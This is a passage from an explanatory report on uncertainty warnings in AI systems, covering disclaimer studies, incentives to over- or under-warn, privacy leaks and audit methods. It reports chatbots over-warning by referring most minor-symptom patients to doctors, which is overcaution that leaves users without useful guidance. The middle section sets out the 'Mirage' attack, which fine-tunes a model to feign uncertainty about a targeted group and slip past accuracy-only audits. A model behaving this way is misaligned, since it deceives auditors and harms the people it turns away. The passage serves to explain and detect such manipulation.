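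Later results are mixed. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of text answers but only 28 percent of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found them in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's responses about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found none in the November 2024 version of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms. The rate evidently depends on the question and on what researchers count as a disclaimer.

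Where disclaimers did appear, they were a poor guide to risk. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the 2022 model added one to 81 percent of its answers about mental health but 0.3 percent of those about medication safety, where a wrong answer can also do serious harm. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether disclaimers tracked harm in ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer barely correlated with the share that were potentially harmful.

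Asking users about disclaimers can't reliably show whether they notice them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people read short passages of advice and rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was between 3.23 and 3.40 with a disclaimer, depending on its position and format, and 3.12 without one. People reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so such ratings are weak evidence that they noticed one. One participant commented that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

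*Always Check Important Information!* (2025) found a similar effect in one of three experiments. A basic disclaimer made no difference, but either a statement about AI's limitations or one about its strengths led people to rate the text as more credible. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reliably make them less likely to be swayed by it.

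*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of warnings and other measures, and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and so did source citations, which make checking easier. These findings favour a warning about thin training data over a standing notice, provided the warning appears only on some answers and points to a source.

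### Too many warnings, or none

Training can produce over-warning if it penalises a missing warning more heavily than a false one. Medical referrals already provide an example of too much caution. Reis and colleagues judged that 77 of the 227 patients had symptoms suited to self-care or a delayed appointment. The published counts imply that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 each told at least 51 of those 77 to see a professional without first waiting to see if their symptoms got worse. GPT-4o classified the replies, with moderate to substantial agreement with doctors. The models reserved most of their urgent referrals for more serious cases. But if nearly everybody hears "see a doctor", the advice doesn't help people with minor complaints decide whether to go, and Reis and colleagues note that it could add to unnecessary use of health services.

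A developer may put warnings on every answer because they are easy to add and give it something to cite in its defense if an answer does harm. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) reports that medical disclaimers and refusals varied more with the chatbot and the date than with the health complaint, and suggests that companies may need them to limit liability. A warning that depends on the company's latest update instead of the user's question doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

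Blanchard and colleagues doubt that disclosure protects an organisation much. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The airline had argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate entity. The case leaves some doubt about what a prominent warning would achieve, because a warning beside the answer is different from correct information on another page. When lawyers filed court papers with citations that an AI had invented, courts blamed the lawyers for not checking. Professional users may therefore carry the risk whether or not the developer warned them.

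Companies are also tempted to do the opposite and never warn, because a chatbot that warns about thin training data looks worse than a rival that has the same gaps but gives no warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also advertises the product, and advertising it as reliable can undo the disclaimer's effect. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about what AI products can do. Regulators can act against a false claim more easily than against a missing warning, especially when nobody outside the company can see the training data.

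A drop in warnings can be reasonable when a model makes fewer mistakes, because fewer of its answers need checking. Sharma and colleagues found that image models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This drop would be justified if the remaining disclaimers were on the answers most likely to be wrong, but the study didn't test that.

### Uncertainty as an excuse

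An institution can also use a model's apparent uncertainty to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian*, a 2025 paper by Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, describes a hypothetical lender that wants fewer customers from a certain group. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender adjusts its model to be "uncertain" about them and sends them to a slow review with demanding paperwork. Many give up, and the lender's records show few rejections.

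The researchers built such an attack, which they call Mirage. The lender starts with an ordinary, well-calibrated model and trains it further. For most applicants, the training still rewards confident, correct predictions. For the targeted group, it pushes the model's probabilities towards these values, where C is the number of possible outcomes and ε is a setting between 0 and 1:

correct outcome: ε + (1 − ε) ÷ C

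each other outcome: (1 − ε) ÷ C

When the two outcomes are repayment and default and ε is 0.2, the model learns to assign a 60 percent probability to the correct outcome and 40 percent to the other. It still predicts correctly, but a lender that reviews every case below 70 percent confidence will review the whole group.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this on loan records, income records and two sets of images. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin. The last column is the gap in the one bin the attack targeted.

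| Prediction | Group made "uncertain" | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap in the target bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age from a photo | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 |
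| Type of object in a photo | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 | 58.5 |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the attack, because accuracy hardly changed. Checking calibration would reveal it, because the loan model was right about 94 percent of the targeted applicants while reporting much lower confidence. The calibration gap in their confidence bin is only 11.4 points, presumably because the bin also included other applicants for whom the model's low confidence was justified.

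An auditor who checks only the overall calibration error could still miss the fraud. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an error of 1 to 3 points, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. At a tolerance of 3 points, the altered loan and income models would both pass. Their detection method, also called Confidential Guardian, therefore checks each bin separately.

The lender won't want to hand over its model, and the auditor can't simply trust the lender's own figures. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems. It lets one party prove that a statement about something secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. Here the check has four steps:

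1. The lender commits to its model, which is like sealing it in an envelope. The auditor can't look inside, and the lender can't swap the model later.
2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset, a set of past cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the sealed model on every case and proves cryptographically that each prediction and confidence score came from that model.
4. The two sides compute the gap in each bin in encrypted form, and the auditor learns only whether every gap is below the agreed limit.

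For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, or about an hour for 9,000 cases. For the model that guessed ages, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per photo. At that rate, the 4,741 photos in its test set would take 18 days. Large language models are far bigger, so the method isn't yet practical for them.

The audit also depends heavily on the reference data. If the data contains no young applicants with low credit scores who want home improvement loans, the auditor has almost no evidence about how the model treats them. The attack became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of the targeted group from the reference data. A lender that supplied the data could leave out the people it mistreats, so the auditor should collect the data independently, even though this is expensive.

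A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be miscalibrated by accident. A lender can also make the manipulation harder to detect by lowering confidence less. With ε at 0.8, the gap in the loan model's target bin falls to 4.2 points, but more of the group's confidence scores overlap with everyone else's, so the lender can't single the group out as precisely.

An auditor can catch a false claim about confidence by checking the model's calibration and accuracy for a group of applicants. A coverage warning would give a dishonest lender a better excuse for treating that group differently, because the lender could say it has little data on them, and this might be true. Good calibration and accuracy would not refute that claim, so the auditor would need the number of training records for each group. Even if the claim is true, it may not justify the treatment. It matters more whether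 the model makes more mistakes on that group and whether reviewing their applications leads to fair decisions.

Outsiders can manipulate detectors too, causing false warnings or suppressing true ones.

### What a warning gives away

A single truthful coverage warning reveals very little about the training data, but a competitor could ask about thousands of subjects and map where a developer's data is thick or thin. If warnings about Finnish basketball disappeared from one version to the next, the competitor might guess that the developer had bought a sports archive. A publisher could use the same method to look for signs that a developer had trained on its articles. Developers therefore have commercial and legal reasons to keep coverage warnings vague.

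The privacy risk is greater for models trained on confidential records. If a hospital's assistant warns that its training data is thin for most names but not for one resident of a small town, anyone who noticed this could infer that the resident has been a patient. An exact count, such as "documents on this subject: 4", would reveal more than the label "thin". The risk is smaller for a chatbot trained on public web pages, since a search engine would usually reveal the same pages. Even so, a developer could show broad labels instead of counts and give no coverage information about private individuals.

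Stronger privacy protection may make the warnings less reliable. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, found that many methods for estimating uncertainty get worse under differential privacy, although one that compares a model's predictions at different points in its training held up. Rare facts are the hardest case for a coverage score, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a handful of records.

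### What an auditor should watch

Each of these failures should leave a trace in the records, though most of the traces also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Users ignore warnings | They act on a falling share of warnings, although flagged answers are wrong as often as before | They check in ways that the system can't record |
| The model over-warns | Warnings increase after a training update, and flagged answers are wrong less often | Users have begun asking about more obscure subjects |
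| The developer warns everywhere | Warning rates are almost equal for common and rare subjects | The product covers only obscure subjects |
| The developer warns nowhere | Almost no warnings appear, even for invented names | The system searches for a source first |
| An institution turns people away | One group gets more warnings, although answers about it are no less accurate | Data on the group really is thin |
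| Warnings leak private facts | A warning about a person changes when one record is removed from training | Results vary by chance between training runs |

An auditor can test whether warnings are useful by comparing error rates for answers with and without them. In the earlier example with a 10 percent false alarm rate, 23 percent of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 5 percent of the rest. If the two rates were equal, users would gain nothing by checking flagged answers first. The auditor can separately test whether the warnings are true by checking them against document counts or planted facts.

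The share of warnings that people act on is hard to measure. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 59.6 percent of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. But in 88 percent of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, though the doctors may not have followed through. A coverage warning is meant to prompt this kind of checking, but a simple override rate would count it as failure. Hospitals that use computerised drug pumps have a better measure. They can count the alerts after which somebody reprogrammed the pump, which *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* calls "good catches". A chatbot's developer could similarly count how often users open a source or correct an answer after a warning.

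When people ignore a warning, the auditor should check what triggers it before blaming them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified medication lists that doctors were right to dismiss, because it appeared when they opened the form before the pharmacists had finished their part.

Averages can also hide the most serious abuse. The targeted loan applicants made up about 2 percent of the test data, so flagging every one of them would raise the lender's overall warning rate by at most 2 percentage points. An auditor would have to compare warning rates across combinations of age, credit score and loan type. With hundreds of combinations, some will look suspicious by chance, so the auditor should confirm any pattern on new cases before accusing the lender.
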